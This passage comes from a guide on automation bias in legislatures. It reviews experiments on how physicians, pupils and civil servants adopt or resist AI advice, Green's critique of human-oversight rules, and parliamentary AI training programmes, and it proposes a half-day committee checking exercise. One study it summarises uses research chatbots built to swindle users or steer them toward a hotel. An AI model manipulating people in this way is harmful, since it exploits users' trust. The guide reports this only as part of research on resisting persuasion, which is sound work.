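| Settles most disagreements correctly by opening the source | 90% | 90% | 87 |

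If the analyst adopts 65 per cent of the AI's right answers and resists 65 per cent of its wrong ones, she improves on her own work but does no better than the AI. She has to resist more than 70 per cent of its wrong answers to beat it without adopting more of its right ones. A course that only makes her suspicious could lower her score from 79.5 to 77, even though it would appear to have worked because she would catch more of the AI's errors. She does best when she looks for evidence, because checking the source can show her when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

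This matters more as the systems improve. Suppose a newer AI is right on 27 of the analyst's 30 errors and wrong on only two of her 70 right answers. It would score 95 on its own. If both her rates were still 65 per cent, she would finish with about 87, eight fewer than the AI alone. She should therefore not overrule such an accurate system on a hunch. A committee may still need her, because someone has to explain the answer and take responsibility for it, and one of the AI's five errors may be in the clause that matters most.

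### When a citation lowers resistance

Citations had a mixed effect on the physicians' judgement. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, and in 34 per cent if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they resisted its answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) if they thought a passage supported it.

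The physicians had good reason to trust a supporting citation. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that a passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. People stop checking when a sign is usually reliable, so the few wrong answers that appear to have a supporting citation are hard to catch.

The gap in resistance is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases. But it does not prove that the citations caused the difference, because the physicians rated the passages themselves and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations at random. Some questions may have been difficult in a way that made both the wrong answer and the passage look convincing. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support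 them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic.

This result can be consistent with the earlier experiment, in which people relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited. That experiment compared answers with and without citations, whereas every answer from CORA had them. A citation can help a reader who opens it and sees that it does not support the answer, but it can mislead one who stops after finding a passage on the right subject.

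In the bus briefing, an LLM might cite section 12 for its claim that councils must consult residents before closing any route, when the section covers consultation only on permanent closures. A reviewer who asks whether the section supports the claim may answer yes. She is more likely to notice the problem if she has to copy the words that support the claim, because she will look for the word "any" and not find it. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that requires an explicit check before a person changes an answer.

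None of these three research teams tested elected politicians. The Dutch civil servants worked for ministries, local and provincial authorities, water boards, the armed forces and the police. It is therefore unknown how legislators would score on adoption and resistance, or whether their staff would do better.

### Forming a judgement first

The order in which people see information affects how much they defer to AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool. People who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis deferred to it more. This was true even of physicians, and the effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first.

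Expertise also made a difference. Among laypeople, an LLM's explanation improved accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Members and aides are experts on some bills but laypeople on most others. An aide who has worked only on housing is probably closer to a layperson on a fisheries bill, so her own first judgement may not protect her much from wrong advice.

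Recording an answer before using AI does not solve the problem for experts either. Every physician who used CORA had done this, and together they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

Making people think before they use an AI's output may help even less with text. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people who wrote answers for a customer-support conversation. They had a reference document and an LLM's suggested answers, some of which contained fabrications. The study tested three ways of making them think before using the LLM's text, including having them formulate their own answer first. These improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the damage from fabrications.

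The participants often wrote a correct answer and then added the LLM's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A writer can include both answers, unlike someone who must choose between two diagnoses. For example, an assistant might correctly tell a constituent that grant applications close on 1 March, then paste in an LLM's paragraph that says 1 May. An office that asks staff to draft first should therefore also ask them to compare the two versions and delete whatever conflicts with the source.

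Writing everything twice would also use up the time that AI is supposed to save, so it makes sense to reserve this method for the few judgements on which a document depends. For example, the legal drafter can write two sentences about what section 12 requires before he sees the LLM's comparison of the bus bill with existing law.

### Pauses and protected time

Software can also make people wait before it shows them an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiments Ashktorab and colleagues summarise, tested such delays, as well as asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer and letting them choose whether to see its advice. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the measures that worked best. A parliament that chooses between two designs by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick the less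 safe one.

A pause gives the reviewer time to think, but she also needs something to check during it. If an amendment cites a statute she has not opened, she will not learn what it contains by waiting thirty seconds. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on workload suggest that she needs time without competing tasks. Her manager can have a colleague take her calls for the morning and can require briefings to arrive the day before a meeting.

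### Confidence signals and warnings

Another approach is to show reviewers where an error is more likely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six medical cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. They told one group at the outset how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, then showed it an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. A control group saw only the recommendations.

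The physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the same group received both kinds of signal, the trial does not show which of them helped. The overall score also does not show whether physicians resisted more wrong advice, adopted more right advice or did both.

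Errors were far more common in this trial than they should be in a parliament's own tools. If one claim in 200 is false, nearly all the lights will be green, and reviewers may learn to look only at the red ones. A green light on a false claim could then make them less likely to question it, just as a citation that appears to support the claim can. The colours would also depend on LLMs, and different LLMs can make the same mistakes. A parliament could reduce this danger by basing the signal on records instead. Its software could mark a citation amber if it cannot find the title in the library catalogue or the section in the official database of statutes. The screen should make clear that a green mark means only that the source exists.

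Caution in an LLM's wording is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four LLMs examples of two things that occurred together, without enough evidence that one caused the other. The models warned that the evidence was insufficient in at least 91.7 per cent of cases when the question had an academic framing, but in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent when asked for practical advice.

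An aide preparing for a committee will usually ask a practical question, such as whether the government should expand a programme. If the answer contains no warning, she should not assume that the evidence is strong. Okumura found that asking the models to reconsider their judgement in terms of cause and effect restored the caution in at least 71.4 per cent of cases. This takes a few seconds and is worth doing, although the experiment tested only the models, not whether readers make better decisions as a result.

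Warning reviewers is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Warnings made no difference to the medical students in the earlier experiment, and even training may not be enough. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed LLM suggestions reduced accuracy despite AI-literacy training. A warning can also make people trust an algorithm too little. After the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch civil servants followed advice from an algorithm less than advice from human experts, although the researchers had described both as equally accurate.

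### A second reader

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, but both need to keep checking carefully. Suppose each reader, working alone, catches 65 of 100 errors. If the second is equally careful and tends to miss different errors, about 12 of the 100 get through. If she sees her colleague's signature and relaxes, catching only 30 per cent of the remaining errors, about 25 get through. If the first reader also relaxes because someone else will read the text later, and catches only half, 35 get through, as many as with one careful reader working alone.

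Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams, so two readers may both accept the AI's output without checking it properly. The organiser can reduce this risk by giving the readers different work. One can check the briefing's citations against the sources, while the other starts with the original submissions and looks for what the briefing leaves out. The second reader should write down her findings before she sees the first reader's notes.

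For the bus briefing, a committee secretariat could combine several of these measures:

- The legal drafter writes down what he thinks the consultation requirement is before he sees the LLM's comparison.
- The clerk has a morning without calls or email to check the claims, and applies the same standard to arguments for and against the bill.
- Beside each claim, she copies the words in the source that establish it. If she finds only a passage on the same subject, she narrows the claim or deletes it.
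- A colleague who has not seen her notes reads the submissions from hospitals, disability groups and school transport companies, and then looks for their arguments in the briefing.

No experiment has tested this combination in a legislature, and it takes time. Copying the words for 40 citations, at half a minute each, would use up the 20 minutes that remained after a full check in the earlier example. The secretariat would then have to shorten the briefing or accept that AI had improved it but saved no time.

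### Green's objection to oversight rules

These measures assume that a reviewer can do the job if the organiser arranges it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) questions policies that rest on this assumption. Legislators have responded to the many injustices caused by government algorithms with rules that permit governments to use algorithms as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision. Policymakers have not thoroughly examined whether people can provide the oversight these rules depend on. If people can't, the rules reassure everyone and reduce scrutiny of the algorithm, while its faults remain.

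In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials checked by hand the applications that an algorithm had flagged. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so the officials reinforced the algorithm's bias instead of correcting it.

A milder version can occur when a parliament answers a question about an AI tool's accuracy by pointing to staff review, as the House of Commons did with its tool for finding duplicate questions. This answer also sets up the reviewer to take the blame for errors. If a false reference appears in a committee report, the clerk who approved it is easier to identify than the official who bought the tool and gave her twenty minutes to check forty pages.

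Imperfect oversight is still better than none, so reviewers are worth keeping. The physicians who used CORA resisted about two thirds of its wrong advice when they had been right, and a committee would rather have a third of such errors than all of them. But this does not answer Green's main point. A parliament that believes its reviewers catch nearly everything may allow AI to do work it would refuse if it knew they miss a third.

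One could also reply that a legislature has more safeguards than a tax office. An official's decision can affect a family at once, whereas a bill passes through committees, debates and opponents looking for faults. These safeguards help more with disputed political claims than with technical references that every party assumes someone else has checked, and invented studies did reach committee reports in Australia.

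Abolishing oversight rules also would not remove AI from members' offices, where people already use it on private phones. Without a weak check, this informal use would often have no check at all. Green's objection is stronger when an institution is deciding whether to buy a system or extend it to a new task, because the institution can still refuse.

His argument suggests that the administration should not count human review as a safeguard until it has evidence that its own reviewers can catch the relevant errors in the time they will have. It is not enough that reviewers know about automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make possible. If reviewers reliably find faulty citations but often fail to notice omitted arguments, the administration could let an LLM suggest studies while clerks continue to summarise the submissions themselves.

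## Training members, staff and managers

Training can teach clerks where to find the current version of a statute and what an LLM's summary is likely to leave out, which they need to know even when they have time to check a briefing. It probably can't eliminate automation bias, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, so a programme should concentrate on specific checks that people will make in their own jobs. It should also include members, since only seven of the 36 parliaments and chambers in COSAC's survey had trained theirs.

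### Finding out what people need to learn

After a committee of members recommended using AI across the work of Zambia's National Assembly, the IT department started by asking every member and employee what they knew about AI. The department's director, Mwaula Solopi, described the survey at an Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar in April 2026. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said they understood the ethical issues and 47 per cent the privacy concerns, and 92 per cent wanted continuous training. The survey also found widespread misconceptions about AI.

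These percentages are probably too flattering, because people were rating themselves. Annelie Lotriet, the deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, told Beatriz Rey in an interview in *AI Is an Institutional Challenge, Not an ICT Project* that people often think they understand AI when they don't, and that she had been one of them. She estimates that around 80 per cent of members know that AI exists but don't really understand it, though this is only her impression and her parliament is still assessing what members know.

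An organiser can get firmer evidence by adding a five-minute task to the survey. Each person could receive a claim and a citation to the section of an act that supposedly supports it, then check whether the section is in force and supports the claim. Someone who rates their knowledge highly but can't find the section needs different lessons from someone who finds it in a minute but has never used an LLM.

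The outside team that helped with Zambia's survey also taught the course, so it knew the gaps when it wrote the lessons. But because trainers have an interest in finding a need for training, a parliament should write some of the survey questions itself.

Christoph Konrath, who leads the training at the Austrian parliament, advised the webinar's audience to also ask what people already know. His team found a stenographer who was fluent in the programming language Python and later helped build the parliament's speech-to-text system. A librarian who can quickly spot invented references and show others how may be the most useful person to find for checking AI output.

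The training people need also depends on their attitude to AI. Enthusiasts mainly need practice in resisting wrong answers, while cynics mainly need practice in recognising when an answer is right. A participant from the UK Parliament estimated that a third of her colleagues were enthusiastic about AI, a third curious but unsure, and a third cynical. Konrath recognised the pattern but thought that Austria had fewer cynics.

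### What each role has to learn

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Training for data literacy and AI literacy* outlines separate programmes for three groups:

| Group | Topics | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| Members | How AI works and what a legislature could use it for; risks; the parliament's own AI policy and systems; ethical principles | None listed |
| Decision makers | The same basics; legal, ethical and social effects; the limits of generative AI; AI laws and policies | None listed |
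| Technical staff | Machine learning; ethics; uses in government and legislation; development tools | Building AI solutions to parliamentary problems; writing prompts |

Nearly all of this is knowledge about AI. The IPU's definition of AI literacy includes critical evaluation, but none of the three programmes includes an exercise in finding errors in AI output. The closest the IPU comes is suggesting that parliaments which mainly use generative AI could adapt the technical programme to emphasise avoiding inaccuracies, fabrications and bias. The lesson on fabrication would then go to the people who buy and build systems. The outline has no separate programme for clerks who summarise submissions or aides who draft amendments.

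A member who votes on an AI law, or on whether her parliament should buy an AI system, ought to know roughly how LLMs work, and the IPU's topics are suitable for teaching this. But a member could finish the programme without ever comparing an AI summary with its source. Since the IPU offers only a "potential outline", a parliament can add a programme for clerks, researchers, drafters and political staff, and at least one exercise for members in checking AI output.

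Solopi's description of Zambia's approach comes closer to what reviewers need. Members learn enough to question AI outputs, while staff and advisers learn to use AI responsibly in their work. Both groups should meet for joint exercises. Lotriet explains why this matters. At a conference in late 2025, she found that parliamentary staff were designing AI systems in which members had little say, as they had with earlier technology. In Zambia, a committee of members leads the Assembly's modernisation. When it discussed AI, members and IT staff learned what each other expected and understood, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

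Training can easily overlook managers because they seldom check anything themselves, but they set the deadlines. A clerk may learn on a course how long a full check takes, then return to a manager who allows half that time. Managers should do the same exercise while being timed.

### Learning about AI, learning to prompt and learning to check

Romania's parliament held a course from 10 to 12 November 2026, with one day for members and two for staff. Two experts from the United Nations Development Programme taught it, Mediafax reported. Gândul's *Andrei Baciu anunță că ONU va organiza un program de formare dedicat* listed the announced topics as how AI works, its opportunities and risks, ethics and security, regulation, and the role of parliaments in making AI policy.

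Andrei Baciu, the deputy who initiated the course, described it afterwards in Digi24's *ONU și AI în Parlamentul României*. The practical part was on the last day, when participants tried AI tools for research, analysis and preparing documents. That day was for staff, so members apparently got only the theory. Baciu considers the lively participation the clearest sign that the course was needed. It may well be, but it doesn't show that participants learned to catch errors. He writes that three days do not transform an institution, and he wants clear procedures for using AI as the next step.

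South Africa's two-day course was similar, covering data, algorithms, infrastructure, ethics, international regulation and how Parliament might use AI, according to Stellenbosch University's *SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI* (2026). Lotriet says that some speeches in Parliament have clearly come from AI without proper editing and contain factual errors. Speechwriters have to practise finding such errors, even if a lecture on algorithms explains why an LLM makes them.

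American courses tend to be more practical, but much of the practice is in prompting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Hackathon Report 2024* (2025) records that participants asked for prompt guides and training. NCSL's *AI Essentials for State Legislatures* (2025), a recorded webinar for legislators and staff, is described as offering an overview of AI, the basics of prompting and demonstrations of research and summarising. The description doesn't mention practice in checking the results, and people who learn only to prompt will produce more text for somebody to check.

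A prompting exercise can easily become a checking exercise. In Wilson's exercise in *Keeping Pace*, a monthly newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, readers ask an LLM what AGI stands for, then ask again in a new chat, explaining that they work on health policy for a member from Iowa and heard the term from a healthcare company. Wilson uses the exercise to show that context changes the answer. AGI can mean artificial general intelligence, but in American tax law it means adjusted gross income, a version of which determines who can get subsidised health insurance. A trainer could add a checking step by asking how an aide would find out which one the company meant, which would require asking the company.

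The Austrian programme comes closest to teaching judgement. Its basic training covers what AI can and cannot do, the law and the parliament's own rules, and the responsibility of the person using AI. Staff also test tools systematically, and the trainers use the results to explain why many of the tools are suitable only for experts in the subject. Researchers who have seen a tool misread a statute they know well have a specific reason not to rely on it for unfamiliar statutes.

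Austria, France and Zambia all teach data protection as part of their AI training. Konrath found that earlier, separate courses on it had been too abstract. *Fall in Love with AI*, an American exercise sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, shows how to combine data protection with AI training. In one exercise, an aide has to write a letter asking other members to co-sponsor a bill. The tips include a reminder that the bill's text is not public yet, so she has to solve the confidentiality problem before she can write the letter. The sheet's format of scenario, task, tool and tips would work just as well for finding errors in a finished letter.

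### Large courses, small groups and peers

More than two thirds of the Austrian parliament's staff have completed basic training, and about 15 per cent take part in groups where colleagues learn from each other. Konrath and Rathmair (2026), in *Democratic Institutions and Infrastructures in the Digital Age*, name two such groups, "Let's Prompt Together" and "Digital Agora", and list lunches and dossiers on particular subjects. The trainers come from every part of the administration and use examples from parliamentary practice, and staff leave with materials they can use immediately. This is the most complete of the programmes described here, although its figures measure attendance and cover the administration, not members.

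Austria also counts the training as professional development, which gives employees a reason to attend and makes it harder for their managers to object. This seems unlikely to attract members, whose careers depend on their party and voters.

The POPVOX Foundation trains US congressional staff office by office because they were often uncomfortable asking their real questions in a large briefing. Its managing director, Aubrey Wilson, described a typical visit in an interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026). Staff start with the chamber's rules and their office's own policy, then learn what an LLM is and watch Wilson prompt the approved models. Many had never written a prompt. If the office has no policy, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* could serve as a first draft, but its instruction to "always fact-check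 outputs" leaves the office to decide who checks them and how.

Small sessions take a lot of trainer time. Congress has 535 voting members, so a two-hour visit to each office would take one trainer 1,070 hours, about half a working year of uninterrupted teaching. A parliament with few trainers could visit committees instead, or start with the offices whose texts reach the most people.

Zambia's Assembly formally appointed enthusiastic members and staff as "digital champions", who tried new tools and promoted them to colleagues. Solopi finds them more convincing than IT staff because their work is similar to their colleagues'. This is plausible, but he gave no figures, and the scheme was meant to speed up adoption. Someone who likes new tools is not necessarily good at noticing the tools' mistakes, so a parliament that wants better checking should also appoint a few sceptical champions.

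At a seminar for members of the Latvian parliament on 18 May 2026, a deputy, Aiva Vīksna, and a technology expert presented AI tools and their uses, and the parliament's security office then explained the risks, according to the Saeima's *Saeimā diskutē par mākslīgā intelekta izmantošanu parlamenta ikdienā*. If Solopi is right that members listen most to each other, this arrangement makes the benefits more persuasive than the warnings. The deputy could correct that by also describing an AI error she nearly repeated in public.

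### What keeps members away

Members have little time, and committee meetings and votes take priority over a course. South Africa's course was open to both members and staff, but Lotriet says most participants were staff, so she planned to repeat it during the recess. Stellenbosch University says it trained more than 200 members. If both statements describe the same sessions, more than 400 people must have attended. More likely, the university's figure includes staff. Organisers should record each participant's role, because a large total may include few members.

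Training during a recess works only if members are not busy in their constituencies. The POPVOX Foundation and the R Street Institute, a think tank, scheduled an online introduction to AI for congressional staff for the short break before Thanksgiving, announced as *A Legislative Staffer's Beginner's Guide to AI*. Wilson's newsletter takes eight minutes to read. A format this short can keep a busy member up to date with the tools, but it provides no feedback when she overlooks a false citation.

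Members' independence is a harder obstacle to training than their lack of time. Some members of Congress have banned AI in their offices, while others have fully adopted it. The IT departments have provided little training, Wilson says, partly because they want each member to decide how far staff should go in using AI. Canadian parties also differ, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). The Conservatives have no specific rules on AI-written speeches, the New Democrats are developing a policy for members' offices with the staff union, and the Greens do not let their leader dictate how members do their work.

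Canada's House of Commons has required members to take a course on preventing harassment. In 2021, new members had until the end of the year to complete it, and sitting members had to repeat it every three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Courses to prevent office harassment mandatory for new MPs* (2021). The course protects members' employees. A chamber could similarly justify a short compulsory session on confidential data, since one member's leak can harm everyone on her committee. It would have a weaker case for requiring members to learn how to check their own speeches.

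Legislatures could also make training a condition of access to AI tools. *A State of the Art Welcome* reports that Colorado's executive branch required employees to take training before they could use Gemini. Members can use a free chatbot at home instead, so they will take the training only if the official tool is better, for example because it can search unpublished committee papers.

The administration of Canada's House of Commons has relied on persuasion. It consulted the parties, and members asked for basic training specific to the House, focused on risk and protection. The House's AI programme began in April 2024 (Lindia, 2025, *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada*), and in April 2026 the administration was planning this training for members and political staff. Parties have since invited the administration to their discussions on innovation. These invitations may be more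 useful than a compulsory course, because a party can add the trainer to the agenda of a meeting its members already attend.

Many members also don't want to look ignorant in front of rivals, journalists or their own staff, though some don't mind. Greg Fergus, a Canadian Liberal, told reporters that he was "an analog man" who wouldn't know how to use AI. For more self-conscious members, a session with one party or one office is safer than a public seminar, and it helps if a senior person admits her own mistakes first, as Lotriet did. In Austria, an 88-year-old researcher was particularly good at drawing reluctant staff into discussions of technology.

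The Norwegian parliament also warned at the webinar that political advisers may know far more about AI than the members they serve, especially about agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. An adviser's agent could search for studies, choose among them and draft a speech, and the member would see only the speech. Canada plans to train both members and political staff, and Zambia wants them to do some exercises together. Konrath stresses the duties of parliament and room for doubt, and quotes a member who said the administration gave him information he never got through his own channels.

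A member needs to ask which sources the agent found, which it rejected and who has read the ones it used, but she doesn't have to match her adviser's technical skill. Skill with AI is different from knowledge of parliament. *Casework Training for MP Staff* points out that many Canadian members hire former campaign volunteers, whose skills differ from those that parliamentary work requires. Such an aide may be able to set up an agent in an afternoon but not know that a committee amended the bill last week.

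### Starting again after an election

In Zambia, 61 per cent of members were new after the 2021 election, the Speaker told a Commonwealth Parliamentary Association seminar. If half of the old members had learned to check AI output, and they were as likely to return as the others, only about one in five members of the new chamber would have had the training. Members who serve as peer champions can also lose their seats.

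Training therefore needs to be a permanent part of the parliamentary calendar. Zambia has launched an institute for the continuing education of members and staff, according to Efficacy News' *MPs Set for Extra Training Under New Parliamentary Institute*. Canada's administration plans to include its AI risk training in the induction of new members.

Induction is a good time to explain which information people may enter into which tool, since new members can leak a document on their first day. Most other training is better left until later, because new members are busy hiring staff and learning the rules of the chamber. An exercise in checking AI output will be more useful two or three months in, when they have a real bill to work on. Political staff also change between elections, so their offices need a session every few months.

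### A half-day session for one committee

A committee could hold the following session once its members and staff know the basic rules. No legislature has tested it. Staff attend for three and a half hours and members for the last ninety minutes, which is probably as much time as most members will give.

| Start | Who | Exercise | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Staff | Sort eight tasks into allowed, allowed with conditions and forbidden | The legislature's AI rules; cards with tasks such as "translate a draft report with a free chatbot" |
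| 9.20 | Staff | Check an AI briefing in pairs | A two-page briefing with ten citations; access to the sources; twenty published submissions |
| 10.20 | Staff | Compare findings | An answer key by a librarian and a legal drafter |
| 10.45 | | Break, and members arrive | |
| 11.00 | Everyone | Ask AI which rule of procedure applies to a situation, then open the rule | An approved AI tool; the rules of procedure |
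| 11.15 | Everyone | Ask the same question in a neutral and a reversed form | Two prompts; saved answers to both |
| 11.35 | Everyone | Members question staff about the briefing | The uncorrected briefing; the staff's notes |
| 12.05 | Everyone | Decide how to handle the next inquiry | The inquiry's timetable; a one-page form |

The briefing should come from the committee's last inquiry, so that everyone knows the subject and nothing in it is confidential. For an inquiry into the bus bill, three of the ten citations could be faulty. One cites a law that does not exist, as some amendments in the European Parliament have done. Another cites a real study that does not support the claim, and the third quotes a section that has since changed. The briefing also leaves out the hospitals' warning about missed appointments. One of the seven correct citations should support a surprising claim, so that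 participants also practise accepting a claim that looks wrong but is correct.

Each pair lists the arguments it expects before reading the briefing. It then opens every source and copies out the words that support each claim. Checking ten citations at four and a half minutes each takes 45 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes of the hour to search the submissions for arguments the briefing left out. Managers also work in pairs. Nobody collects individual scores, so that an experienced clerk can admit she missed the outdated section.

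The exercise on procedure gives members a quick success. Scott Reid, a Canadian Conservative, did something similar when a heckler was drowning him out during question period. He asked an AI tool which rule the interruption violated so that he could report it to the clerk, according to CityNews. This is a sensible use of AI because the answer is short and the clerk can look up the rule at once. The trainer can then show a less suitable case, such as the wrong legal advice that an AI tool gave a member of the European Parliament, and ask the members in the training whom they would have called first.

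In the next exercise, members read an LLM's answer to "What is the evidence that closing rural bus routes saves money?" and say what they would conclude from it. They then read the answer to "What is the evidence that closing rural bus routes fails to save money?" The trainer needs saved answers for this exercise because a live LLM may not change its conclusion when someone reverses the question.

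Members then have ten minutes to read the uncorrected briefing and write down questions for the staff. The trainer can suggest a few if they get stuck:

- Which parts did an LLM write?
- Who opened the source for this claim, and what did it say?
- Which argument from the submissions is missing?
- Which sentence would you want a lawyer to confirm?

Staff use their notes to answer questions. If they do not know an answer, they say so, and the members decide whether they could still use that part of the briefing in a debate.

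In the last 25 minutes the committee chooses which documents in its next inquiry will get a full check, names the people who will do it and sets the time by which they must receive the text. The manager has to be present for this, because someone must agree to move other work. Afterwards, each participant should be able to do the following without help:

- A member can ask what the AI contributed and who checked it, and will take a legal answer to a lawyer before acting on it.
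- An aide can trace every citation in a speech or amendment, and can ask for the opposing evidence before giving the member an assessment.
- A clerk or researcher can compare a summary with the submissions and report an important omission as well as a false statement.
- A legal drafter can show which words in the current act support or contradict the AI's account.
- A manager can estimate how long a full check will take and set a deadline that allows for it.

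Some members will miss the session. An aide who attended can repeat the questioning exercise in the member's office in half an hour, using the member's next real briefing.

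## Testing whether the training has worked

To test whether a course has worked, an organiser has to give people a mix of correct AI outputs and outputs with known errors, then compare the decisions of trained people with those of similar people who have not taken the course. Attendance figures and participants' opinions of the course and of how much they learned are easy to collect, but they do not show whether a clerk will notice an outdated section in her next briefing. The closest evidence of this kind comes from studies of physicians, school pupils and volunteers recruited online, not from legislatures.

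### Why self-ratings are not enough

People's opinions of their own skill can be almost useless as a guide to how well they work with AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) asked 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 how they saw ChatGPT and how well they monitored their own thinking. The pupils then worked on six science problems with an LLM's help. The correlation between self-ratings and scores was 0.01 for the questions about AI and 0.04 for those about thinking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

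Training can also change behaviour in a way that self-ratings do not explain. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as an LLM in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing between two acceptable replies. The study randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, the players rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 in the video group.

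Each participant then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means, and one steered people towards a featured hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 per cent lower among the players than among people who had watched the video, with a plausible range from 4 to 65 per cent. For example, if a chatbot persuaded 40 per cent of the video group, it would persuade about 28 per cent of the players. No real money changed hands, and the researchers did not test how long the effect lasted.

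Fan and colleagues found no sign that higher self-rated literacy accounted for the drop in persuasion. They also acknowledge that the game seems to have built a general resistance, because players resisted the charity as well as the swindler. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). This may be a sign of better judgement, but only about a third of the comparison group paid the swindler, so the averages come from few people.

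### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested how people with AI training respond to wrong advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically, which is more training than staff in the Romanian or South African parliament received.

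The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, chosen at random, all the recommendations were correct. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians.

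The physicians given correct recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The trained physicians' 14-point loss is good evidence that 20 hours of training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training failed. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented nearly half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 8, it did harm.

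Two related trials also lacked an untrained comparison group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who could use an LLM scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those who had only conventional resources. The researchers concluded that this underscored a "critical need for AI education". But both groups had been trained, so the difference measures the effect of access to the LLM. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. All participants in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also had AI training, so that trial measured the effect of warning signals rather than training.

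Zwaan and colleagues also object that wrong information from any source would have an effect like the one in the trial with deliberate errors. A physician who hears a wrong opinion from a senior colleague will probably do worse than one who hears a right opinion. The trial cannot rule this out, because it varied whether the advice was right but not who gave it. It also had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may be due to right advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

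To isolate excessive trust in machines, researchers have to present the same advice under two labels, one attributing it to a machine and the other to a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this with Dutch civil servants, who followed an algorithm less than they did consultants. Zwaan's objection therefore weakens the claim that the physicians were biased towards automation in particular, but it does not make the wrong advice less damaging. The objection also gives parliaments a reason to include some human-written memos in any test.

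### Experiments that compared kinds of training

A short explanation of how LLMs fail may only make people more suspicious. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final school year to read one of two texts. One described how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and students spent about four minutes on it. The other contained only general information. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles and could accept or reject ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for half of the puzzles.

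| | General text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The increase in rejected wrong answers was small enough to be due to chance, but the increase in rejected correct answers was not. Readers of the literacy text still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The experiment had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and four minutes of reading is much less training than a course. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. They suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments.

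Students who rejected a wrong answer seldom found the right one. Across both groups, they found it in 22 of 69 cases, or 32 per cent, when guessing among the four options would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Similarly, a clerk who senses that a claim about a statute is wrong still has to find out what the statute says.

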